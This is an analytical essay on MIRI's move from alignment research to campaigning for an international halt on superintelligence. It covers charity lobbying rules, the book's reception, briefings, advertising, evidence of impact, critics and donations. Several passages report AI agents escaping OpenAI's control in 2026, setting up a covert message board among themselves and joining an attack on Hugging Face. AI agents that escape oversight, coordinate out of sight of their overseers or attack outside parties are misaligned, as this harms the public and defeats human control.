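The strategy divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as a book or a website, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, such as an interview or a social media post, which responds to the news and soon disappears. Someone might hear a MIRI researcher on a talk show, look up the website, read the book and then follow MIRI online. MIRI decided to begin with rock content and planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with it.

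MIRI also said it would not organise protests, although some staff attended them as individuals. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because it already had more requests for his time than he could meet. It also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones, it would be too late. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's control in 2026 later gave the public such a demonstration, without MIRI's involvement.

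### What charity law allows

MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work.

Charities that want a more exact rule can choose a limit that depends on their spending. They may then use 20% of the first $500,000 for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. For a charity that spends $8 million a year, as MIRI expected to do in 2026, this comes to

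$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 0.05 × $6,500,000 = $550,000

At most a quarter of that may go towards urging the public to contact legislators.

The law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence particular legislation. MIRI can therefore explain the danger to a senator, or ask people to think about AI when they vote, without lobbying in this sense. A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives start to negotiate it, so MIRI can also urge the White House to seek one. In the summer of 2026, MIRI asked its readers to contact their representatives and ask them to publicly support an international halt, but it didn't name a bill.

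The limit would matter much more if Congress took up a serious proposal, but the ban on election work already matters. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the political action committee Tomorrow Together won all six races in which it spent money in the November 2026 midterms. The committee backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, which MIRI cannot legally do.

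### A slow start

MIRI began 2024 with two communications staff and hired three more by the end of April. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe, one of the new writers, described a year spent mostly on preparation. The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but he was surprised by how much they disagreed about what would persuade people. Senior staff knew the many ways clever, technically minded people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and Duleba concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

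Discussion settled some of these questions, and MIRI began testing others. One writer tried out services that quickly measure how people respond to a message. Duleba held long conversations with people with varying knowledge of AI to see how they reacted to each part of the argument. Howe said this work had produced some new hypotheses, but much of the testing remained.

The new website missed its planned launch dates in 2024, and some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of the year. For 2025 the team resolved to err on the side of publishing in time, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

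MIRI expanded its communications team again after the book came out. In December 2025 the team had about seven full-time staff, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI (2026) reported that it had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. The team grew even though MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, which aimed for $6 million, raised only $3.4 million. Small donors gave $1.8 million, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching grant. Other large donations came later.

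### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. It reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, and The New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible named it one of the best books of the year. Journalists tended either to call it essential reading or to dismiss it. By the summer of 2026 it was available in seven other languages, including Spanish and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year.

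MIRI did not publish the book to make money. The authors had said they would probably never earn any money from it, and MIRI wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. A year after publication, MIRI was giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

The book also has a large online supplement. Duleba planned such a reference in the 2024 strategy, to cover the detail and complications that a short popular book has to leave out. It serves the readers who she hoped would hold MIRI to a high standard.

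Before publication, MIRI collected endorsements from people who rarely agree, including the economist Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; the geneticist George Church; a retired three-star general; and several former directors at the White House National Security Council. The actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also praised it.

A list of endorsements includes only people who liked the book. In a discussion of *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter called the endorsements extremely weak evidence that the book was right and wanted MIRI to warn readers more clearly that it had selected them. The commenter still found them significant because other people in AI safety had sought similar endorsements for years and failed, so getting them suggested that public figures no longer feared being associated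 with the subject. That interpretation is fair, and it makes the endorsements a sign of a change that began before the book went on sale.

### Briefings and testimony

Bourgon, Soares and the Technical Governance Team handle most of MIRI's contact with policymakers. MIRI (2025) reported that Bourgon testified in late November 2025 to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics, describing the extreme risks of the race to build superintelligence. Around the same time, Scher spoke about verification to the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General.

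In early 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the meeting, and a two-minute extract spread widely online. On 30 April he hosted a livestreamed forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. At the forum, he said countries should work together on AI, as they had on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

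Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026 and recommended it. In late February he referred to the book when he announced that he was working on a bill to increase funding for keeping AI controllable. MIRI welcomed the news but added that a domestic law could not replace an international agreement.

In 2024 and 2025, MIRI's governance team also joined the working groups that drafted a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, hoping to make the rules more relevant to AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. This may be the easiest of MIRI's efforts to assess, because a researcher could compare successive drafts of the code with what MIRI's staff proposed and see whether any of their proposals remained in the text.

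### A news channel and an advertising campaign

With the book finished, MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026, respond more to the news and help other people warn their own audiences about AI. Its main new project that spring was AI StopWatch, a channel that publishes AI news and commentary every day, with daily digests and a podcast. It covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes readers who come for the other subjects will be more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger. The broader coverage is a change from MIRI's single blunt message in 2024, and MIRI describes the channel as an experiment.

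MIRI staff also appeared often on other people's programmes, and published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, calling on the US government to lead a global halt. Soares took part in a panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI had said in 2024 that it would leave protests to others. It still did not organise them, but its newsletters later advertised two marches in San Francisco by a group called Stop the AI Race, and Soares planned to speak at the first.

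In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. The first of its seven terms is that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control. As evidence, MIRI cites the summer's investigations of OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up their own message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

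rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. It says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but gives no reason, and it doesn't define the word, which some viewers may take in Trump's sense of AI in general. rcc didn't object to an emotional appeal, but thought that this one would only convince people that extinction is bad. Another user thought the film was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

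Duleba's strategy supports both sides. She wanted wave content to send people to a fuller argument, and the film can do that without containing the argument. But she also wrote that only people who understand the danger will support strong laws, and viewers would have to visit the website to gain that understanding. Counting how many viewers visited it, and how long they stayed, would be an easy first test.

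### How many people MIRI reached

MIRI says that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have received millions of views. The claim is plausible because they appeared on national television and some of the most popular podcasts in the United States. But several views may come from one person, and some may last only a few seconds.

The book's place on the bestseller list partly measures how well MIRI organised people who already agreed. MIRI asked its supporters to buy the book and later told them that it might never have made the list without them. Ticket sales for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears but which MIRI did not produce, have the same limitation, because MIRI urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, take groups and even hire whole cinemas. The film's makers said it earned more in ten days than a typical documentary does in its entire run, but the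 roughly 80,000 tickets it sold in that time amount to fewer than one for every 3,000 American adults.

MIRI and others disagree about whether public attention to the danger of AI lasted. At the end of 2025, MIRI wrote that news coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. The introduction to a 2026 interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, claims that people moved on after 2023 and started using AI to plan birthday parties. Both claims are impressions. Counting the articles about AI that mentioned extinction each month would show which is closer to the truth, and whether the book's release made any visible difference.

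### Whether it changed minds

MIRI's most direct evidence comes from a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in 2026. A survey recorded people's views on extinction risk before and after the talk. MIRI wrote that the talk "made waves" according to the survey, but its newsletter gave no figures. Hardly anything else happens between the two sets of answers, so any change probably comes from the talk. But people who choose to attend a talk about a science book at Harvard aren't typical voters, and a survey taken as they leave can't show what they will think a month later.

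MIRI's other evidence is less formal. Its staff found that friends and strangers knew more about the issue than before and took it more seriously. They also found their meetings with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, and several members of Congress told them the book had been a valuable influence on their thinking. These statements are some evidence of the book's effect, since the members should know what influenced them. But the members also had reason to be polite to people they were meeting, and MIRI didn't name them or say what they now thought.

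Polls cover many more people but rarely include the right question. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of American voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in November 2026. More voters said this of other issues, including government corruption and the cost of living. The 56% would include people who voted because of their electricity bills as well as people afraid of extinction. The answers also don't show whether a voter wanted a halt, a tax or a different site for a data centre. Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

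Lawmakers leave a better record than voters because they make public statements with dates. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) graded what each member of the next Congress had said about catastrophic risk from AI. He found that 42 of 100 senators and 120 of 435 House members had made statements taking the risk seriously. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first grading. Amram checked its grades for nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House, so the Senate count is more reliable.

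Forty-two senators is a lot for a subject that few of them discussed before 2023. Amram's count is compatible with Sanders's statement at his April forum that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, because senators can express concern individually without debating it. The count doesn't measure support for a halt, since a senator can take catastrophic risk seriously and still want American companies to win the race, as many officials in Washington do.

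### Whether it changed policy

Sherman's announcement is the clearest link MIRI can show between its work and a legislator's action. He held the book at the hearing and mentioned it in his announcement. But he had warned about superintelligence in a 2007 speech, eighteen years before the book appeared, so his concern did not come from it. Having a recent bestseller to point to may have helped him get attention for his bill, but it is impossible to tell whether he would have proposed the bill without it.

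The most ambitious proposals in Congress are still far from what MIRI wants. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan under which independent auditors would judge whether a company was doing enough to prevent catastrophes. According to an aide, companies would have to do whatever the auditors considered necessary. The bill's most controversial part would override state AI legislation for three years. The bill resembles an off switch in that a strict auditor might stop a dangerous project, but it assumes that companies will go on building more capable AI.

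Anthropic came closer than Congress to MIRI's position. In June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow down work on the most advanced AI, or stop it for a time, so that alignment research and society could catch up. This is roughly the case for an off switch, though Anthropic was referring to a temporary pause. MIRI publicised the statement but did not claim to have influenced Anthropic. *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026) notes that by September OpenAI and xAI had supported Anthropic's call for a slowdown, and that Washington rejected it.

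None of this means that the campaign has failed, even though governments haven't agreed to a halt. MIRI never expected quick success, and in the earlier illustration it was enough to raise the chance of a halt from 4% to 5%. Nobody could observe such a small change in the probability of an event that will happen once or not at all. Even if governments had agreed to a halt, MIRI might have deserved little of the credit. But people can measure whether MIRI is changing the opinions and decisions that a halt would depend on.

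### Other causes that pushed the same way

In their September 2026 review of the year since the book came out, Yudkowsky and colleagues briefly mention its reception, then describe what AI systems had done. Coding agents had learned to complete tasks that took programmers hours. By March, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a national intelligence service, and in April the company started Project Glasswing to prevent a computer security crisis. The escapes at OpenAI followed in May. These events gave people plenty of reasons to become more worried about AI that didn't involve MIRI.

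The timing also suggests that these events did more than the book. Seven months after it came out, Sanders complained that the Senate had still not seriously discussed the threat. AI companies called for a slowdown within weeks of the summer's incidents, and the 20 leaders who asked the UN to consider an institution for AI cited recent cases of systems breaking through safeguards. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reported that OpenAI was by then promoting a rival, US-led set of rules.

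People inside the AI industry raised the alarm too. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic helping to make their models more capable, resigned from Anthropic and published a letter giving his reasons. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) told readers that if they had recently started to worry about the end of the world, the letter was probably why. Duncan is a harsh critic of the community around Yudkowsky, but Amram, who sympathises with its concerns, also treated the letter as an example of the kind of event that could win popular support for new laws. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself had run a television-style commercial in July implying that AI could kill everyone.

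Interest in Congress had started to grow before the book. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written during the 2025 fight over whether to suspend state AI laws, found the new concern more serious and more durable than the first wave in spring 2023, though its writer admitted that this might be wishful thinking. Still, comparing Congress before and after the book's release in September 2025 would overstate the book's effect, because some of the rise was already happening.

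MIRI also has allies with much the same goal, and some of them reach more lawmakers than it does. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the group briefs members of parliament individually. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes doing this in Canada, at first alone. Between July 2025 and November 2026 he personally briefed more than 135 lawmakers, including over 100 members of the House of Commons. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement.

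Ishual's results suggest that a group can ask openly for a ban and still get meetings, which supports one part of MIRI's strategy. They also make the effect of Bourgon's testimony much harder to assess. He spoke to one Canadian committee during the same months that ControlAI was meeting roughly a third of the House of Commons. If a Canadian politician now supports a halt, ControlAI is the more likely reason, but the politician may have heard from both.

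The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for a pause since its open letter of 2023. Its first newsletter of the year, *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), went to more than 70,000 subscribers. In March it joined ControlAI, the campaign group PauseAI, religious organisations and trade unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, in supporting *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. The unions can reach people who would not read a book by Yudkowsky.

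MIRI's effect is even harder to show because it has decided to support other people's work. If it helps someone make a popular video, the video may change many minds without most viewers ever hearing of MIRI. This could be a very good use of its money, but donors will find it harder to see what they paid for as MIRI gets better at carrying out its plan.

The causes may also depend on one another. People who had read the book may have seen the escape of OpenAI's agents as an early sign of something worse, while others may have seen a computer fault that engineers had fixed. If so, the campaign mattered because it prepared people for the news, as Duleba expected rock content to do. Dividing the credit between the campaign and the escape would then make little sense.

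### How to separate the causes

An experiment could test whether MIRI's argument changes how people respond to news about OpenAI's agents. Researchers would randomly divide a large sample into four groups. One would read MIRI's argument, one a news report about the agents, one both, and one an unrelated article. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone whether they supported an international halt.

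Suppose support was 40% among those who read the unrelated article, 45% among those who read the argument, 50% among those who read the news and 60% among those who read both. The argument alone would have added 5 points, the news alone 10, and both together 20, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. That would be evidence that each makes the other more persuasive. The researchers should also test MIRI's belief that blunt language works better, for example by comparing Yudkowsky's TIME article with a milder text.

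If opinion is about evenly divided, a study needs around 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups. Detecting an extra 5 points from combining the texts would take about twice as many people in each group, or more than 12,500 altogether. A survey company could run such a study for a small fraction of MIRI's outreach budget.

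People in a study have to read what researchers give them, whereas most people ignore advertisements. MIRI could test its advertising under ordinary conditions by choosing at random which cities get it first. If support for a halt then rose from 40% to 46% in those cities and from 40% to 44% in the others, MIRI could attribute about 2 points of the rise to the advertising. News about AI would reach all the cities, so its effect would largely cancel out. The New York campaign alone can't provide this comparison, because opinion in one city may differ from the rest of the country for many other reasons.

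The book's translations allow a rougher comparison, because regular polls in those countries might show a change after each release. The Dutch, Brazilian and Japanese editions had release dates within about a month of one another in spring 2026, and the German one was due months later. But publishers probably choose markets where they expect interest, and too few people read any one book to change national poll results much.

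Briefings are the easiest to test, since MIRI and ControlAI can choose whom to invite. They could list lawmakers, invite a random half in the first six months and the rest later, and compare the public statements each half made before the second round. The comparison should include everyone invited in the first round, even those who declined, because lawmakers who accept are probably more sympathetic already. Someone who doesn't know which lawmakers were invited first should grade the statements. Amram updates his record every week and also tracks members' positions on four policies, so much of the data already exists.

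At the end of 2025, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments were working. It had adopted the strategy eighteen months earlier and released its book, its largest single effort, two months earlier. By then, the best chance to survey readers before they opened the book had passed.

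## Whether MIRI is the right organisation to campaign for a halt

Someone can support a campaign for an international halt without thinking that MIRI should take part in it. For most of its history MIRI hired mathematicians and engineers and wrote for technical readers. Many other groups can brief politicians and buy advertisements, but few could do MIRI's kind of research. On this argument, research was MIRI's comparative advantage, and MIRI should have left the campaign to others.

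### The dissent of MIRI's research manager

MIRI published a version of this argument itself, in a footnote by Lisa Thiergart to its January 2024 strategy update. She signed it only as Lisa, but Bourgon thanked her by her full name in another footnote. MIRI had hired her the year before partly to plan new research strategy, so she was objecting to MIRI giving lower priority to work she had just taken charge of. This gave her a reason to defend research, but she also knew better than most people what MIRI's researchers could do.

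Besides wanting more research, Thiergart disagreed with MIRI about how it should persuade people. She thought strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, were missing, rather than philosophical ones aimed at the public. She thought MIRI was perhaps uniquely able to supply those technical arguments. She considered persuading company decision makers and building a scientific consensus more promising than hoping for major regulation within one to three years. She also wanted researchers outside the companies to work out how regulators could use measurements of AI systems in safety standards.

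Those three years are nearly over. No government has adopted a halt, and most new policy is about testing and reporting, so her doubts about quick regulation were reasonable. It is harder to say whether she was right about the companies. The company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 did so soon after the summer's incidents, and there is no sign that technical papers persuaded them.

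MIRI took up part of Thiergart's proposal. In 2024 its Technical Governance Team, which she founded, published a paper on what tests of AI systems can and cannot do to prevent catastrophes. But MIRI closed the agent foundations team, whose experience she had also wanted to use. After two years at MIRI, Thiergart moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, where she directs a task force on Security Level 5, a standard meant to protect AI models from theft by the most capable states. The task force wants American AI companies to be able to reach this level within one to three months of deciding to. The job fits her belief in working through companies and standards, though it doesn't show why she left MIRI.

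### What supporters saw in the change

Many readers welcomed the new strategy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one admired MIRI, as one of the oldest alignment groups, for having the humility to put policy ahead of its own research, and guessed that the decision had been painful for people who had spent their lives on the technical problem. Another had wanted the change for some time but thought that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that a campaign would need different skills.

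MIRI made the move to campaigning mostly by changing its staff. The campaign therefore draws more on MIRI's leaders, name and savings than on its research skills, which weakens any claim that two decades of mathematics prepared the organisation for politics.

MIRI's history may still help its campaign. One reader of the newsletter announcing the team's departure (MIRI, 2024) suspected that MIRI's advocacy would be more credible if it emphasised that it was founded to bring about superhuman AI, with no concern for safety. People may listen more readily to someone who once wanted to build a technology than to someone who always opposed it.

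Transformer's *Book Review* found Yudkowsky and Soares's message important and their book a chore to read, but it also described a bad side effect of MIRI's past warnings. It said Yudkowsky's early warnings about the power of AI had proved intoxicating as well as alarming, citing the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. A campaign aimed at heads of government could have the same effect on a larger scale.

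MIRI's staff have considered this danger. After the strategy update, Wei Dai suggested other messages, including that people could not be trusted with godlike powers even if alignment succeeded. A staff member replied that it was risky to turn governments' attention from rogue AI to people misusing AI. Politicians who believe that somebody could control a superintelligence have a reason to get it first.

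MIRI's main claim to a special role was its candour. In December 2024 it wrote that few scientists were candidly explaining the danger to policymakers or the public. That was a good reason to start campaigning then, but it is a weaker one now that ControlAI and others openly ask for a ban. MIRI still stands out for its detailed draft treaty, which few campaign groups could have written.

Some people doubt MIRI's candour. One forum user called the 2022 "Death With Dignity" post deceptive. The user later apologised for the comment's bitter tone, but pointed out that more readers had agreed with it than disagreed. Another user replied that people usually find MIRI honest whether or not they like it, and that the post was needlessly confusing rather than dishonest.

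### Whether MIRI changes its mind

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier called Yudkowsky and Soares "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence does not change what they already believe. Collier herself takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and considers Yudkowsky the founder of the field.

Collier's main example is the change in how people build AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about systems that programmers would design by hand, and he was sceptical of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. She says he expected at the time that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. The book argues instead that AI will have alien values because developers grow it and cannot put morals in by hand. It reaches the same conclusion even though the technology is completely different.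 Collier asks why the book discusses present methods at such length if any superintelligence would be deadly however people made it. She also thinks that training on human writing may count against the argument, because it gives AI human values and ways of thinking.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered her criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. As he understands it, Yudkowsky's case never depended on one AI design. An AI capable enough to end war or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe even if its makers understood every part of it, and training makes this worse because it produces AIs that their makers don't fully understand. Sabien compared the situation to playing against the chess program Stockfish, which is easy to predict will win even though its moves are hard to predict. Yudkowsky could likewise be wrong about which methods would succeed but right about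 the outcome. Sabien added that the book and its online supplement had already dealt with Collier's point about human writing.

This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, because an argument that never depended on the old technology can still hold after the technology changes. The chess comparison is less convincing. People know that Stockfish will win because it has beaten so many of them, but nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. One forum user also objected that Sabien was defending the claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, rather than the book's claim that it would kill everyone. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims and said that MIRI's predictions about deception and hacking were coming true.

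Sabien's defence also makes it harder to say what evidence would change MIRI's mind. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that charge in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their critique of the book. They are not neutral either, since they wrote it in reply to critics who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

Collier also wrote in the review that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and that gradual progress would give people more than one chance to get alignment right. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written a takeover story in which the explosion comes only after the AI has won. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, though lessons from earlier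 space missions would help.

Collier conceded that her wording about the explosion was inaccurate. She still thought the story needed a sharp break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones, and she doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to take over the world. Biologists had told her, for instance, that the kind of bioengineering in such stories would take many slow experiments. Her main objection was to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. She would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post, is also less confident than they are, but argues that their title is probably true and that they were right to say what they believe.

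The disagreement that remained after the exchange matters less for a halt than for the book, because a government doesn't need to be certain of extinction to want to prevent it. It could share Collier's view of the risk and still sign a treaty.

The praise for MIRI's humility and Collier's complaint are compatible because they concern different beliefs. MIRI has dropped one plan after another, including research it had spent many years on, but since about 2003 it has held that superintelligence would be disastrous unless somebody solves alignment first. This long-held belief doesn't hinder a campaign for a halt, but it would be a handicap if governments later asked MIRI whether alignment research had progressed enough to end one. Governments would then need other advisers as well.

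### Whether MIRI avoids informed sceptics

In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, one commenter wrote that humanity's best hope was a flaw in MIRI's argument, and that MIRI should therefore spend more time with people who could find one. The commenter guessed that Matthew Barnett had put about 100 times as much effort into engaging publicly with MIRI as MIRI had with him. Another reader replied that MIRI should give priority to "curious and important newcomers", such as policymakers and national security officials who had not made up their minds. This reader thought debates with sceptics were also useful, but less so.

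That order is sensible for a small staff. But an official who hears MIRI's case will probably ask an adviser about it, and the adviser may already know the sceptics' objections. Good public answers to those objections would therefore help MIRI persuade newcomers too.

MIRI has published more of these answers since the book came out. Harms also wrote a long and friendly reply to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom he praised for arguing in good faith. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accused the philosopher William MacAskill of putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. MacAskill complained that it misstated his views. He said that he wanted to try many approaches at once, and that the book came closer to relying on a single one.

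*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that infighting like this among people worried about AI could give everyone else an excuse to ignore them all. It asks the two sides to explain clearly why their beliefs differ. Harms and Collier came close to doing that, but only after Collier had published her review.

Wei Dai warned that MIRI could damage its allies' credibility as well as its own. He thought that if MIRI campaigned on a large scale and turned out to be wrong, the public might blame everyone who had called for a pause.

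### Tone, technical standing and output

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI tend to respond angrily to criticism and try to humiliate the people who make it. The critic thought this was bad for research and would be worse for advocacy. Harms's replies show that this charge is too broad, but he admitted that MIRI can be abrasive in dismissing other people's hopes.

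A style that irritates specialists may work well on the public. One forum user found Bourgon grounded and reasonable on a Politico podcast and hoped he would nudge Yudkowsky towards the same style, because Yudkowsky's TIME article had not seemed professional enough. But the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate this risk, had measured the article's effect on readers and told MIRI that the numbers were "actually pretty good". Officials may respond differently, though Yudkowsky is not usually the one who meets them.

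The same critic questioned Yudkowsky's technical standing, writing that he has no training or research experience in deep learning and that in about 2015 he still expected older, rule-based methods to lead to general AI. Another user found a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had already rejected the usual methods of that kind, and the critic later admitted to misremembering important details. Sabien replied that experts are divided about Yudkowsky, and that respected ones such as Geoffrey Hinton do not dismiss him. The critic drew a fair distinction in response, saying that Hinton agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but has never vouched for his knowledge of deep learning.

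MIRI's standing therefore depends on the subject. Its governance researchers have published detailed work on chips and inspections, and one of them won an award for it. MIRI (2025) also reported that people in government and at think tanks found the team's work useful, though MIRI selected the praise it reported. None of this gives MIRI more standing on the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares still represent the organisation publicly on that claim.

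MIRI's slow start gave critics another reason for doubt. At the end of 2024, a reader of MIRI's annual update could find only two governance papers and four media pieces featuring Yudkowsky. A member of the communications team replied that the list was incomplete but that public output had been "quite small". MIRI published much more in 2026, including a policy memo about an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Still, MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived within two years, so a year of little output was a large loss.

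### Who paid for the research and who pays for the campaign

Donors' decisions are also evidence about the change, because donors could have given their money to someone else. The table shows the main recorded gifts from before and after the change.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, over three years | $3,750,000 |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $2,652,500 |
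| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors | $1,802,437 |
| December 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,600,000 |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14.6 million in four years, even though its reviewers had been unimpressed in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists alignment research, workshops, a summer fellowship and internships among the planned uses of the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee, and used the same method for the much larger 2020 grant.

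Support on this scale had ended by 2024, when MIRI received about $600,000 from all its donors. This doesn't show that Open Philanthropy rejected the new strategy, because MIRI had received major gifts in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back its research, so it had no urgent need for money and ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

MIRI lived mostly on its savings in 2025. In December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, partly because its shares and bonds had done well. It didn't know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign, and thought raising money might be easier or harder than before. A year later MIRI had spent about $7.1 million and expected to have $10 million left. Its reserves had fallen by $6 million, so donations and investment gains had covered only about $1 million of the year's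 spending.

Moskovitz's gift is the clearest sign that an earlier backer accepted the change. He and Cari Tuna run the foundation Good Ventures, which makes grants through Open Philanthropy, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. Some of the money for the earlier research grants therefore probably came from them, and his 2026 gift was larger than any of those grants. MIRI has not published his reasons.

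### What the missed target shows

MIRI set a fundraising target of $6 million to fill a gap in its reserves. It likes to hold enough money for two years, which meant $16 million at its expected budget of $8 million a year. It hoped to raise $4.4 million of the target from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million. Donors gave about 41% of the $4.4 million, and the total came to 57% of the target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) nevertheless describes this as the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history, counting the matching grant.

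The result shows that small and medium-sized donors would not have paid for a campaign as large as MIRI planned. Their gifts would have covered less than three months of its 2026 budget, and much of the money may have depended on the match. About 71% arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day, and MIRI's first count put the total from donors just over the $1.6 million needed to secure the whole grant.

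The shortfall doesn't show that donors would have preferred MIRI to continue its research, because MIRI didn't ask them to pay for that. MIRI pointed out that cryptocurrency prices were low, and that it has usually received large gifts from cryptocurrency investors when prices were high. Some people may have wanted a halt but thought ControlAI would make better use of their money.

The mix of donors is more informative. The 155 donors who had given before supplied 62% of the money, about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors gave about $3,500 each. Many old supporters therefore accepted the change of strategy, and it attracted new ones. But MIRI did not say how many past donors gave nothing, so outsiders can't tell how many it lost.

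An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million in January to complete the fundraiser, and Moskovitz gave his $10 million soon afterwards. MIRI raised $16.3 million in total and says that its reserves roughly tripled. With the $10 million it already had, it now has about $26 million, enough for more than three years of spending at $8 million a year. The two donors gave 79% of the money raised, and the 350 others gave only 11%. MIRI can now hire and plan with confidence, but its income depends on very few people, and the size of their gifts reflects their wealth more than how well the campaign works.

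### The request for a list of results

While MIRI was raising this money, a possible donor on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its projects and budgets from the past several years. The donor suspected that MIRI had kept most of its work secret because publishing it would be dangerous. In that case, MIRI could still say how many hours a secret project had taken, what kind of project it was and whether it had produced anything.

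A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason. MIRI publishes some lists and budgets, but it wants to be free to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. So it was asking for money only from donors who accept that many projects will fail and an occasional one may succeed greatly. The employee said that donors who want a specific, measurable product should give less to MIRI.

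The donor was not satisfied, since other charities also change direction and run unusual projects but still tell donors what worked, what failed and why. Another user thought MIRI deserved especially close scrutiny because Yudkowsky had accepted that his preferred policy might increase the risk of war.

Speaking personally, the employee praised the agent foundations team highly, called the book another clear success, and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying even though it failed. The employee thought that projects needed an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller, clearer projects succeeded more often. The employee could not offer comparisons to help a donor judge MIRI's next projects, because MIRI planned to try things it had never done before.

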